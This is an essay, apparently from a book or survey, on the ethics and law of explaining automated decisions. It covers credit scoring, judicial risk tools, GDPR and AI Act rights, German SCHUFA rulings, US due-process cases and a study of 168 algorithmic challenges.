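She could also ask what information the system uses, since its success might depend on her medical history or the websites she visits. Lazar points out that courts exclude some evidence that bears on whether a verdict is true, and suggests that browsing history shouldn't affect anyone's credit. If she objects to the lender using such information, her complaint is about procedure, even though the lender's answer was correct. Or she may think that turning people away without giving a reason treats them badly.

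We should be a little careful with these reactions. We have only known lenders that make mistakes, so we may keep suspecting mistakes even when we try to imagine a lender that makes none. In some settings, nobody could establish that a system never errs. Lazar notes that when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, the prediction can't be checked against what the defendant would have done if released, because there is no fact about that.

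### Respect for people who can reason

One argument for explaining correct decisions is that people can weigh reasons and accept or dispute them. An authority that decides about someone without giving reasons ignores this ability and treats her as an object to be sorted. On this view, it owes her reasons even when its decision is right.

*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) attributes a view like this to the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. He holds that a judge should not treat a person in a legal procedure as a thing to decide about, but should inform and consult her about the facts and how the law applies to them. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw has similarly argued that people can lose self-respect when government officials judge them through a process they can neither understand nor take part in, even if the officials judge correctly.

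People can reason, but it is less clear that giving them no reasons for a decision insults them. A lottery gives no reasons, and neither does a friend who declines a dinner invitation. Defenders of the argument can answer that a lottery doesn't judge anybody and the friend has no power over us, while the lender judges the applicant and controls something she needs. But then the duty to explain depends on the lender's power as well as the applicant's ability to reason, and the lender may owe her little if she wanted the loan for something she doesn't need, such as a television.

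The philosopher Elanor Taylor, quoted on the blog downes.ca, raises a different problem. Asking for someone's reasons treats them as a rational being, and an automated system isn't one. Taylor compares this to asking a cloud why it rained. But the applicant can ask the lender, which is run by people who chose the system and could have chosen another. This seems right, though it changes the answer she can expect. The lender can truthfully reply that it uses the system because it is never wrong. That is a fairly good reason, but the lender could give it to everyone it refuses, and it contains nothing about her that she could discuss or dispute.

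Some writers think an unexplained decision can do harm even when it is correct. Metikoš and van Domselaar cite the idea of *hermeneutic harm*, which people suffer when they cannot make sense of how AI contributed to a decision about them, whether or not it made a mistake. Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, argue that giving adequate reasons is a significant part of respecting people's agency. They also worry that if many government agencies rely on predictions nobody understands, people will be able to explain less and less of public life. A single opaque lender would hardly add to that problem.

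The finding that people feel more respected when courts explain their rulings suggests that they take an explanation as a sign of respect, which makes withholding one harder to excuse. The finding can't establish that courts owe people explanations, though, because people can feel respected without being respected.

### Speaking up for oneself

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a computer model to rate its schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complicated and belonged to an outside company, and teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to tell them why. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

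Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses this case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations. The argument rests on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, which is the ability to tell decision-makers what they want the rules to be (representation), plan their lives to meet the rules (agency), and get mistakes and unfairness put right (accountability). Vredenburgh argues that opaque decisions threaten this interest, that only explanations can protect it properly, and that providing them isn't too burdensome.

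Much of this still applies to the infallible lender. There are no mistaken predictions to correct, but borrowers still need to know how to qualify, and citizens can't argue against a rule they have never seen. On an account like Vredenburgh's, the applicant can still have a right to an explanation even if she has no plans to borrow or campaign, because the right protects an interest that people generally have. But this makes explanations valuable mainly for what people can do with them, which is a different ground from respect.

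Vredenburgh limits the right to an explanation to hierarchical institutions that people can't reasonably avoid. A lender could object that nobody has to apply for a loan, but Vredenburgh includes private companies that distribute goods people need for a fair chance in life. That probably covers a mortgage or a student loan, but not every store card.

A more serious objection is that people may need only evidence that something has gone wrong, not an explanation. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. No employer explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, used that information to file a discrimination complaint.

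Vredenburgh replies that most applicants don't have a father who is a lawyer. Someone who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score has evidence, but she may not realise that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor sign of it. She needs to know the employer's reasons to see what is wrong with them. This argument is convincing for real employers but less so for the infallible lender, whose signs are never poor. In that case, the argument for an explanation has to rest on representation and agency.

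Cost is the hardest part of providing explanations. A simple explanation may leave out what matters, while a detailed one may be useful only to people who can afford an expert. Tailoring explanations to each person would avoid both problems but be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes giving people a broad description of the rules and the reasons for them, with free help from experts such as welfare caseworkers.

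Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments shows how a broad description of a system can be enough. The system took people's yearly income and assumed they had earned it evenly across the year. Suppose a man earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits. The system would assume he had earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which he earned nothing, and conclude that he had claimed too much. Once people knew the general method, they could spot the mistake without an explanation of their own case.

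Some systems may be too complicated to summarize accurately. Vredenburgh would forbid such a system when it distributes serious harms or things that people are entitled to, and those people have no chance to learn how to meet its rules. Forbidding it could do considerable harm. Suppose 600 of 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble if released. An explainable system that is wrong about one in ten of those 600 would jail 60 people needlessly, while an infallible system that is too complicated to explain would jail none of them.

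Vredenburgh thinks that we should be able to justify a policy to each person it affects. The 60 could reasonably object to sitting in jail so that other people can be given reasons. The 400 whom the infallible system jails could answer that nobody had told them how to avoid jail. If the comparison were this stark, the 60 would seem to have the stronger complaint.

### Power that people can inspect

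Lazar is concerned more with what powerful organisations owe everyone than with what the lender owes the applicant. Power over other people is in tension with their freedom, their equality and their control over their shared life. So those who hold it should follow public rules and have the community's permission, even when their power serves good ends. Lazar's *publicity requirement* is that people must also be able to find out whether these conditions are met. They can do so only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

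Some philosophers reject the starting point and think that whoever uses power well has a right to it. Alex John London's defence of well-tested but unexplained medicines lends support to this view. Lazar replies that we would have reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, just because he is a dictator. Medicine is also unusual, since researchers can test treatments in trials, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same result. These conditions are often missing when an organisation uses AI to govern people. The infallible lender has passed every possible test by definition, so Lazar would need the dictator argument against it.

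That argument works better for governments than for lenders, because a dictator's subjects cannot leave, while a loan applicant may have other banks to try. If all those banks used the same secret system, its owner's power over credit would be closer to a dictator's. Lazar thinks that large online platforms already govern people in this way. He doubts that clicking "agree" counts as permission, because staying offline means giving up too much to be a real alternative.

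To defend the publicity requirement, Lazar imagines a town that picks 100 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick something up, nobody can tell this constable from an impostor. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constables authority, because authority depends partly on people being able to recognise it.

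*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads officials to violate the public's rights and their own duties. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties, so standards for human rulers may not apply to them with the same force. This usefully narrows the general objection to opacity if an opaque system leaves everyone's rights intact. But the people who decide to use an algorithm still have duties, and without some explanation it is hard to know whether they have fulfilled them.

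Lazar also considers someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. This person seems less in control of his life than someone who makes the same choices knowing why they are right, and Lazar thinks the same is true of a community that relies on systems it can't understand. The comparison only partly fits the infallible lender, because the horoscope follower succeeds by luck. People who follow a system that is never wrong have an excellent reason to follow it, even though they don't know the reasons behind each answer.

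A justification of the decision alone wouldn't satisfy Lazar. It could show that refusing the applicant was acceptable, but not how the lender reached the refusal or who had the authority to make it. Lazar still asks for fairly little: the rules, the evidence, the people responsible, and whether small changes in the data would have altered the result. None of this requires a complete account of a neural network.

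Lazar argues that if a decision was justified, the person refused will often have no valid complaint, but the rest of the community will, because somebody is using power over them all that they can't check. On this view, an organisation could meet its duty by explaining its system to elected representatives, in private if necessary, without sending the applicant an explanation.

### The case against a right to explanation

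In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of automated decision-making. They consider three possible rights: to an explanation of a particular decision, to an explanation that meets the standards of public reason, and to an explanation of the whole automated system. They argue that each is superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what makes explanations valuable. They also think it is arbitrary to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science.

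Karlan and Kugelberg accept that an explanation is sometimes the only thing that would catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to explanation. An infallible lender applying a sound standard would produce no such cases. Whether it would still owe applicants an explanation depends on whether giving reasons is itself a way of respecting people or only a means to something else. If it is only a means, Karlan and Kugelberg have a strong case, because an auditor or an appeal may serve the same purpose better, but if it is a way of respecting people, nothing else can replace it.

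In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues made a different criticism, arguing that people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. A judge's mood or upbringing may influence a verdict, but the judge won't mention it in the judgment, and the parties argue about the stated reasons. Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should likewise only have to provide the kind of reasons people argue about. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, Zerilli's group would accept approximate explanations made without looking inside the model.

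Lazar agrees that nobody should have to reveal the contents of their mind, but points out that institutions can explain a great deal without this. They can state which procedure an official followed, what evidence was used and whether similar people got the same treatment. Applying one standard to humans and machines therefore still leaves a substantial duty to explain. An appeal court can also hold a judge to their stated reasons, and lawyers can cite those reasons in the next case, whereas an approximation of a model's reasoning written after the decision doesn't constrain what the model does next.

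The demand to treat human and AI decisions equally can also favour explanations. If we think a loan officer who is never wrong still owes a reason to the people she turns away, it is hard to see why replacing her with a computer should free the lender from that duty.

### Due process and the price of error

American courts have faced the same question when deciding what the Constitution's guarantee of due process requires. The guarantee applies to the government, not private lenders, so the leading case concerns a government benefit. George Eldridge was receiving disability payments when officials concluded that he was no longer disabled. They told him why and let him respond in writing, but stopped the payments without an in-person hearing. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that he was not entitled to a hearing until after the payments stopped.

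The Court weighed three things: how much the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistaken decision and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards. Put simply, a safeguard is worth having if

reduction in the risk of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard

Suppose a mistaken decision costs someone $10,000, and a hearing would cut the risk of that mistake from 10% to 6%. The hearing is worth 0.04 × $10,000 = $400 per case, so the government should hold it if it costs $300 but not if it costs $600. (The Court did not put numbers on these factors or treat them as a strict formula.) For an infallible agency the reduction in risk is zero, so on this calculation a hearing or an explanation would be worth nothing.

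Mashaw objected to the ruling in an article published the same year. He argued that the Court had treated procedure as a way to avoid errors at a reasonable cost, and had neglected other values that due process might protect, including dignity and equality. Someone who loses her income after a process she had no part in may feel that she doesn't count, even if the decision was correct.

The Court's test, though, has the advantage of giving some idea of when to stop adding procedures. This matters because, as the Court noted, money spent on procedures may ultimately come from the people who deserve benefits. The dignity argument gives no such guidance, since if respect requires a written reason, it is hard to say why it doesn't also require a meeting, or a meeting with someone senior. One way to combine the two approaches would be to treat a basic explanation as something the government owes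 everyone, and to weigh costs and errors only when deciding on anything more elaborate.

### Four theories and three questions

Even people who agree that an authority owes explanations can disagree about what kind. Metikoš and van Domselaar consider courts that use AI, and compare four theories of why procedures matter:

- Utilitarians want the greatest benefit for society. The version discussed here comes from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who wanted procedures to minimise the combined cost of errors and of the procedures themselves.
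- Followers of the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin think that people have a right to the outcome the law entitles them to, even if society would gain from denying it. Procedures matter because they protect this right.
- Dignitarians, such as Waldron, think that procedures should treat people as rational and autonomous.
- Relational theorists turn the psychologists' relational account into a moral claim about how institutions should treat people.

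An explanation can be *general*, describing how the system usually works, or *specific*, describing how it reached one result. ADELE, a pilot system for judges in Italy and Bulgaria, can predict case outcomes but offers only a general explanation. INACIA, a Brazilian system that uses a language model to assess whether cases have legal merit, gives specific reasons for each assessment, though these may not reflect how it reached the assessment. The table summarises Metikoš and van Domselaar's answers for each theory, followed by their own view.

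| Theory | General or specific? | Faithful or merely plausible? | Accept lower accuracy for interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Specific for finding errors in a case, general for showing reliability, and either only if worth the cost | Faithful, though large savings could justify a system without faithful explanations | Only if total costs don't rise |
| Dworkinian | Specific | Faithful | No, if it makes wrong verdicts substantially more likely |
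| Dignitarian | Specific | Plausible can be enough, if it allows a reasoned debate | Interpretable models are welcome but not required |
| Relational | Specific and easy to understand, with general information to show that the system is sound | Plausible can be enough, if it shows care and respect | Not required, and the theory gives little guidance on the trade-off |
| Metikoš and van Domselaar | Specific | Faithful | Sometimes, so that people can challenge errors effectively |

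The theories largely agree about specific explanations but disagree sharply about faithful ones. Utilitarians and Dworkinians need faithful explanations because people can't find a system's errors from a false account of it, but they have little use for an explanation once they know the decision is right. Dignitarians and relational theorists have a reason to explain even correct decisions, but on this reading they could accept an explanation that isn't true of the system.

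That result ought to trouble anyone who cares about dignity. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of her debt, when the system actually relied on her postcode. She writes a careful reply about her debt. The lender has given her something to reason about, but her effort is wasted because her debt made no difference to the decision. It is hard to call this respect, especially if the lender knew the explanation was false. A dignitarian could therefore insist that explanations be faithful too, or at least that the lender admit when it is guessing.

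Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, would go further and avoid such explanations. They call explainable AI "fool's gold" and think it better to face the trade-offs openly. Metikoš and van Domselaar share some of this worry, fearing that friendly but unfaithful explanations could make people feel fairly treated while the system keeps making mistakes.

They therefore start from the relational theory, because it takes account of people who lack the money, time or knowledge to defend themselves. To this they add a requirement that explanations help people improve the outcome. They also suggest that a less accurate system could produce better verdicts if people can challenge it. This is possible, but it depends on how many errors people catch, and experiments on explained advice give little reason to expect that they will catch many. The suggestion also doesn't apply to an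 infallible system, because no challenge could improve its outcomes.

### Judges who explain the ruling but not the tool

Judges already have to give reasons for their rulings, but they may owe a further explanation when they use AI. The European Convention on Human Rights gives parties a right to a reasoned judgment and to see the relevant documents the court holds. Metikoš and van Domselaar knew of no European ruling on what this means for AI tools, but they read the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, as giving people a right to learn what role such a tool played, even when it only assisted the judge.

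The argument against explaining the tool is that a ruling should be judged by its stated reasons. If these are sound, it shouldn't matter whether the judge found them with the help of a clerk, a textbook or a chatbot. This is persuasive when a tool only helps to find past cases, because the other side can look those up, but not when the tool supplies one of the reasons. "The defendant is likely to reoffend" is a good reason for a longer sentence only if the prediction is good, and the defendant can't dispute the prediction without knowing something about where it came from.

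A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after referring to a risk score from COMPAS, a program whose maker kept its method secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, but ruled that judges who use such scores must explain which other factors independently support the sentence, and that reports containing the scores must carry warnings about their limits.

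This protects defendants from a sentence that rests only on a secret score. But a judge who was swayed by the score can usually find other reasons afterwards, and the ruling will then give plausible reasons that don't reflect how the judge decided. If the score makes no difference, it is hard to see why the judge should consult it.

A better rule would separate how the judge used the tool from how the tool works. Any judge can state what she asked it, what it answered, and why she followed or rejected the answer. This would address the point about double standards, because it concerns her reasoning and not the model's calculations. It would also give the defendant something specific to challenge. Explaining the model is harder because, as Metikoš and van Domselaar point out, a judge who uses an opaque system can't get a faithful explanation of it either. This may be tolerable for a tool that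 translates documents, provided somebody checks the translation. If the tool influences the length of a prison sentence, the court could choose a model it can explain.

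## Contesting a decision in law and in practice

A defendant who knows what a judge asked a risk tool can dispute the tool's answer only if someone is required to hear the objection. *Contestation* means challenging a decision before someone who has the power to change it. The loan applicant contests her refusal if she takes her receipt to a credit officer who can correct the record and reverse the decision, but not if she complains to a chatbot that passes nothing on.

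Both motives give her a reason to want this. She may know things about her debts that no auditor could find in the lender's files, so a challenge can catch mistakes that other checks miss. It also gives her standing, because the lender has to answer her even if it was right all along. In the experiment on Kim's loan, the right to contest made the procedure seem fairer. (Theories of procedure differ over whether a challenge matters for its results or as a form of respect.)

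A challenge can serve accuracy without serving procedural legitimacy, or the reverse. A lender could correct wrong figures through an online form that no person reads, which would remove errors without giving anyone a hearing. Or it could invite applicants to a friendly meeting with an employee who can't open their files, which would let them be heard but leave any errors in place.

### A letter that hides the mistake

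Suppose the applicant has paid off most of her debt and now owes €5,000, but the lender's record still shows €15,000. Her true score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 0.5 = 4.5, above the cut-off of 3, so the lender's own rule would approve her. The lender doesn't know its record is out of date and sends her an explanation. The table shows four true explanations of its decision that it could send, and what she would learn from each.

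| What the letter states | What she can learn from it |
|---|---|
| "We would have approved you with an income of €37,500." | Nothing seems wrong |
| "We would have approved you with €5,000 less debt." | Nothing seems wrong, and she may think she has to clear her whole debt |
| "We would have approved you with a debt of €10,000." | She owes less than that already, so there must be a mistake |
| "Our records show that you owe €15,000." | The record is wrong, and by how much |

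The first three are counterfactual explanations that are faithful to the formula. Only the one that states a total debt conflicts with something she knows. The advice to reduce her debt by €5,000 is the most harmful, because she might spend her savings on a problem that exists only in the lender's database.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* has a similar example, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual about that ratio could alert her to the mistake. But errors in records tend to be random, so nobody can know in advance which counterfactual would expose one. The paper recommends that the bank take the simpler step of showing people their records and asking whether they are right.

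None of the four statements shows whether the weight of 3 on debt is sound. This applicant doesn't need to know, since with the correct debt figure she would get the loan at any weight up to 6 (2 × 3 − 6 × 0.5 = 3). Another applicant with the same income who really owes €15,000 would need to know, because a weight of 2 would get her the loan. Seeing her record would only confirm that the lender had copied her debt correctly.

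### Which counterfactual to give

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* defines contestability as giving people information they can use to demand that a decision be revoked. To start a review, the information only has to show a serious possibility that the decision is wrong, not prove it.

Even by this fairly lenient standard, counterfactuals are less useful for challenging a decision than for getting a better one next time. Suppose an employer rejects Kenji, but its system would have chosen him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. The extra year may be the smaller change, and it is the better advice, since he can gain experience but can't change his race. But his grounds for complaint come from the counterfactual about race. Most facts that an employer mustn't use are ones people can't change, so one counterfactual will seldom serve both purposes.

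An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send can choose one that doesn't reveal discrimination. If it had to send every relevant one, it would need to run many more tests. With two forbidden characteristics, such as race and sex, it would have to test changing each one separately and both together, because a system might reject Kenji's female colleague only for the combination. With *n* characteristics there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 63 for six characteristics and 1,023 for ten, even if each has only two possible values.

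Some challenges also depend on knowledge that few people have. In another of the paper's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have predicted this if he weren't vegan. The pattern is reasonable, since vegan diets often lack iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the pattern probably doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him argue that he is an exception, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why his veganism matters to the prediction.

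The paper proposes letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker. The organisation that made the decision would then no longer choose the counterfactual. The number of questions is limited because someone who could ask as many as they liked might reconstruct the model or infer private information. The argument is philosophical, so it offers no evidence on how many people would find a mistake this way. The paper also accepts that caseworkers could make the arrangement costly.

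### Evidence that should reverse a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical proof. It judges decisions by the decision-maker's own standards. For example, a lender that means to refuse only people with more than a 10% risk of default should reverse a refusal if the applicant's risk turns out to be lower.

Suppose an explanation suggests that asking for a bigger loan would have raised an applicant's chance of approval, which seems backwards to her. If her intuition is right, the model has misjudged the risk of somebody with figures close to hers, but not necessarily her own. The paper proves that when counterfactuals, LIME and a related technique conflict with sound intuitions, they can reveal errors in cases similar to a person's own. It also gives counterexamples in which the decision about that person is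 still correct. Since most models are wrong somewhere, this evidence gives a lender little reason to change its decision.

An applicant has a much better case if the lender used wrong data about her. If correcting her recorded debt changes the model's answer, the refusal was a mistake by the lender's own rule. To prove this, she assumes that the model is right and doesn't examine its weights. That assumption helps her because the lender could dispute it only by casting doubt on a model it uses every day.

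She could also point to disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 models that fit its repayment records about equally well and differ only in minor choices, such as the random number that starts the training. Seventy refuse her and thirty approve her. If refusing her is right, thirty models are wrong, and if approving her is right, seventy are. A model picked at random is therefore wrong about her with a probability of at least 30%. In general,

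chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that refuse)

The 30% figure describes picking a model before anyone knows its answer, not the chance that her refusal is wrong. If refusing her is right, all seventy models that refuse her are right, including the one the lender picked. But even if she turned out to be a bad risk, she could still fairly object that a random number decided whether she got a loan. So the evidence that the paper presents as a sign of error may support a complaint about unfair treatment at least as well.

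Finally, she could offer relevant facts that the model never considered. Suppose 100 people have her exact figures and 30 of them would default. The lender refuses them all, so it wrongly refuses the 70 who would repay. Twenty of the 100 can show a signed contract for a better-paid job, and only one of these would default. If the lender approves those twenty because of their contracts, it makes one mistaken approval and 51 mistaken refusals, so its mistakes fall from 70 to 52.

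The paper proves that, for ideal models, extra evidence like this never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true if the lender treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but a cautious lender can make more mistakes. Suppose it approves 200 people, of whom 10 will default, and then learns that all ten are among a group of 80. That group's default rate is 12.5%, above the lender's 10% limit, so it refuses all 80 and wrongly turns away 70 people. Those 70 would probably disagree, but the lender would consider this an improvement, because a 10% limit implies that one default is as bad as nine lost customers. By that measure, its losses fall from the equivalent of 90 lost customers (10 × 9) to 70.

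In practice, a lender seldom has a model that can take a new kind of evidence, so the applicant has to persuade an employee that her contract matters. The formal account also covers only disputes about facts. Someone who thinks a 10% limit is too strict, or that the records reflect past discrimination, has to make a moral argument. The account works best when both sides want the same thing, as when a borrower who will repay applies to a lender that wants such borrowers. It leaves open who should provide the evidence when their interests conflict.

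### What European law requires

When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a computer alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 22 generally entitles that person to human intervention and "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". Because expressing a view is a separate right, the law seems to protect the chance to be heard as well as the correction of errors. Article 15 gives people access to the data an organisation holds about them and to meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

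The EU Court of Justice interpreted that last phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The Court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to a court or regulator, which would weigh the agency's interests against hers.

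The Court's reasoning is mainly about detecting errors. People need to understand how an organisation used their data so that they can check whether the data are correct and the use is lawful, and contest the decision. But the judgment also refers to people's right to express a view, which they can use without having found a mistake. The judgment requires an account of what the agency actually did, so an explanation that is merely plausible is not enough.

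The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have led to a different result. This alone could fail the applicant with the outdated record, since a counterfactual about income would give her no information about her debt. In the EU she could also use her right of access to see the €15,000 figure, and she would be wise to request both the explanation and the data.

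Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to decide when the right to an explanation begins. The case concerned the credit bureau SCHUFA. It holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice had ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the score largely determines whether someone gets a contract. Before that ruling, banks could blame SCHUFA for a refusal, and SCHUFA could reply that the bank had made the decision.

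Four people sued SCHUFA for more detail about how its scoring method worked. They already had their stored data and a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent out over the past year, with the estimated chance that they would pay and a risk rating for each type of data (Schebitz, 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). A court in Dresden ruled largely in their favour.

On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court set aside the rulings against SCHUFA and sent the cases back to Dresden. But the written judgments still limit what the company can withhold, Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*. When a score was decisive for a contract, SCHUFA must tell the customer what rating it gave each kind of data and how much each rating counted. It can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. The judges doubted, however, that the right to this information covers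 the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

A refused customer can't see how the bank made its decision, so she would struggle to prove that the score was decisive. The Federal Court found that six appeal courts had required too much proof from people in her position. The lawyer Beata Hubrig writes in a commentary that courts will now presume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal closely follows the score's transmission.

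Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (roughly, "transparency only once it hurts"), criticises the ruling because people get the fuller explanation only after they have been refused a loan or a flat. She thinks this reduces a right to control one's own data to a way of limiting damage afterwards. The criticism is strong if explanations are meant to improve accuracy, since a badly chosen weight is already wrong before anyone is refused, and finding it early would spare people harm. Requiring a decision first makes more sense if an explanation is something an organisation owes the person it has decided about. But the judges were applying a right that the GDPR ties to automated decisions, and they didn't have to choose between these aims. People can also check their stored data without waiting for a refusal.

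Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not, because it applies even when a person makes the final decision using an AI system's output. It covers uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including most credit scoring. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, and any delay to the rules that define those systems could limit Article 86's effect until they apply.

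The Act's preamble describes the explanation as a basis on which people can exercise their rights. That could mean correcting an error or complaining of unfair treatment, so the article supports both motives. But the article doesn't create a right to contest the decision. An applicant could learn exactly what part the system played and still need another law to oblige somebody to reconsider.

British law is more explicit about fair treatment. Article 22C of the UK's version of the GDPR has been in force since 5 February 2026, and applies to significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. An organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. People can make representations without having found a mistake, so the applicant could explain that she borrowed while caring for her mother. But the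 article doesn't specify how detailed the information must be. If a lender told her only "you did not meet our criteria", she could still respond, but she wouldn't know which issues to address.

### Two American rulings on secret scores

Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant whose judge had seen a COMPAS score, argued that the program's secrecy stopped him from checking whether his sentence rested on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered in 2016 that he could check the inputs, because the score relied on his own answers and his public criminal record, and the report listed them. He could not see how the program weighted those inputs, which is like seeing the €15,000 in the loan example but not the weights.

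Loomis also complained that the score described groups of offenders, not him. The court replied that a judge who considers the score alongside other factors can still treat the defendant as an individual. That reply addresses fair treatment, but the court's answer to his main complaint covers only errors in his file, not errors in the score's weights.

A federal court in Texas took a stricter view in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district used a private company's model to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company kept the method secret, so teachers couldn't reproduce their scores. The judge noted that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faults in the code, and that teachers had no meaningful way to find out. The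 judge refused the district's request to dismiss the teachers' due process claim without a trial.

The district had also told teachers that it couldn't correct one score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and could change other teachers' scores. One teacher's successful challenge might therefore lower a colleague's score. The loan formula doesn't have this problem, because correcting one applicant's debt figure doesn't change anyone else's score.

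Both courts were concerned mainly with error, but they disagreed about how much of the calculation a person must be able to check. The stakes don't obviously explain this, since six years in prison is worse than losing a job. They disagreed perhaps partly because the Wisconsin judges saw the score as one factor among several, whereas the Houston district had used its scores as a basis for dismissing teachers. The Texas judge didn't order the company to reveal its method, and suggested that the remedy for an unfair secret score is to stop using it. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores the teachers couldn't verify.

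### What happened in 168 challenges

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people or public agencies challenged a decision involving an algorithm. The cases cover employment, credit and insurance, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, benefits and online platforms. Stewart recorded how well the organisation had explained itself and whether the challengers got evidence, such as the system's inputs or its results for other people. Stewart counted a challenge as successful if it led to a judgment, a court order, an official finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

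Of the 120 cases that had ended, challengers won 101 of the 109 in which they had at least some evidence and 1 of the 11 in which they had none. The table compares evidence with explanations.

| Explanation the organisation gave | Won, with evidence | Won, without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, such as weights or thresholds | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General factors only | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| None | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

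Good explanations seem to have made no difference. People with evidence won almost every time, even when nobody had explained anything, and the four who had a detailed explanation but no evidence all lost. The only success without evidence came from California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits after a public outcry. (The totals in the table differ slightly from the overall count because Stewart's figures don't quite agree, with 12 losses without evidence in one place and 10 in another.)

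These figures don't show that giving people evidence would make them win. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, claimants may drop a case when the evidence disappoints them, and judges may be more willing to grant access when a claim looks strong. The definition of access makes the problem worse, because someone with a specific, testable claim already has a stronger case. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having partial access if they could make a specific claim, such as that a system penalised people over 50, and as having none if their claims stayed general.

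Another limit is that one person classified all the cases, though a second look at 50 of them two weeks later gave the same answer on access 94% of the time. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the cases that had ended, and they always got evidence, so the high success rate is a poor guide to how a refused borrower acting alone would fare. The comparison also depends heavily on unfinished cases, which include 17 of the 28 without evidence. If all 17 succeeded and every unfinished case with evidence failed, which is very unlikely, the success rates would be 64% without evidence and 72% with it.

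In six cases against online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithms but lost because Section 230, an American law, protects platforms from liability for much of what their users post. Stewart distinguishes between having access to evidence and having a law that recognises the complaint. A challenge can also fail because there is nobody to hear it, the reviewer has no standards to apply, or the organisation admits a mistake but doesn't correct it.

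Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves, much as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* recommend. In one of Stewart's invented examples, a hiring system scores Maria, who is 58, at 0.42, and she needs 0.60 to pass. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference.

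The loan applicant could enter her true income and debt. The system would approve her, so she would discover something was wrong even without seeing the lender's record. She could work out the system's weights from a few tests, but she still couldn't tell whether they were sound.

Stewart would allow each person 50 tests, which is enough to check one wrong figure but too few to try every combination of six forbidden characteristics. Stewart also suggests standard sets of tests that run automatically, since few people would know what to try. A dishonest company could make its system behave better during tests than in real decisions, as some carmakers did with emissions, so regulators would have to run unannounced checks.

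Stewart argues for such a right on grounds of fair procedure, saying that a claim should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the claimant couldn't get any. The argument doesn't depend on people winning more often, but the 168 cases show only who won. To find out whether access also gives people standing, a researcher would have to ask those who lost how easily they accept the result. If it does, those who saw the evidence should find the result easier to accept than those who never saw any.

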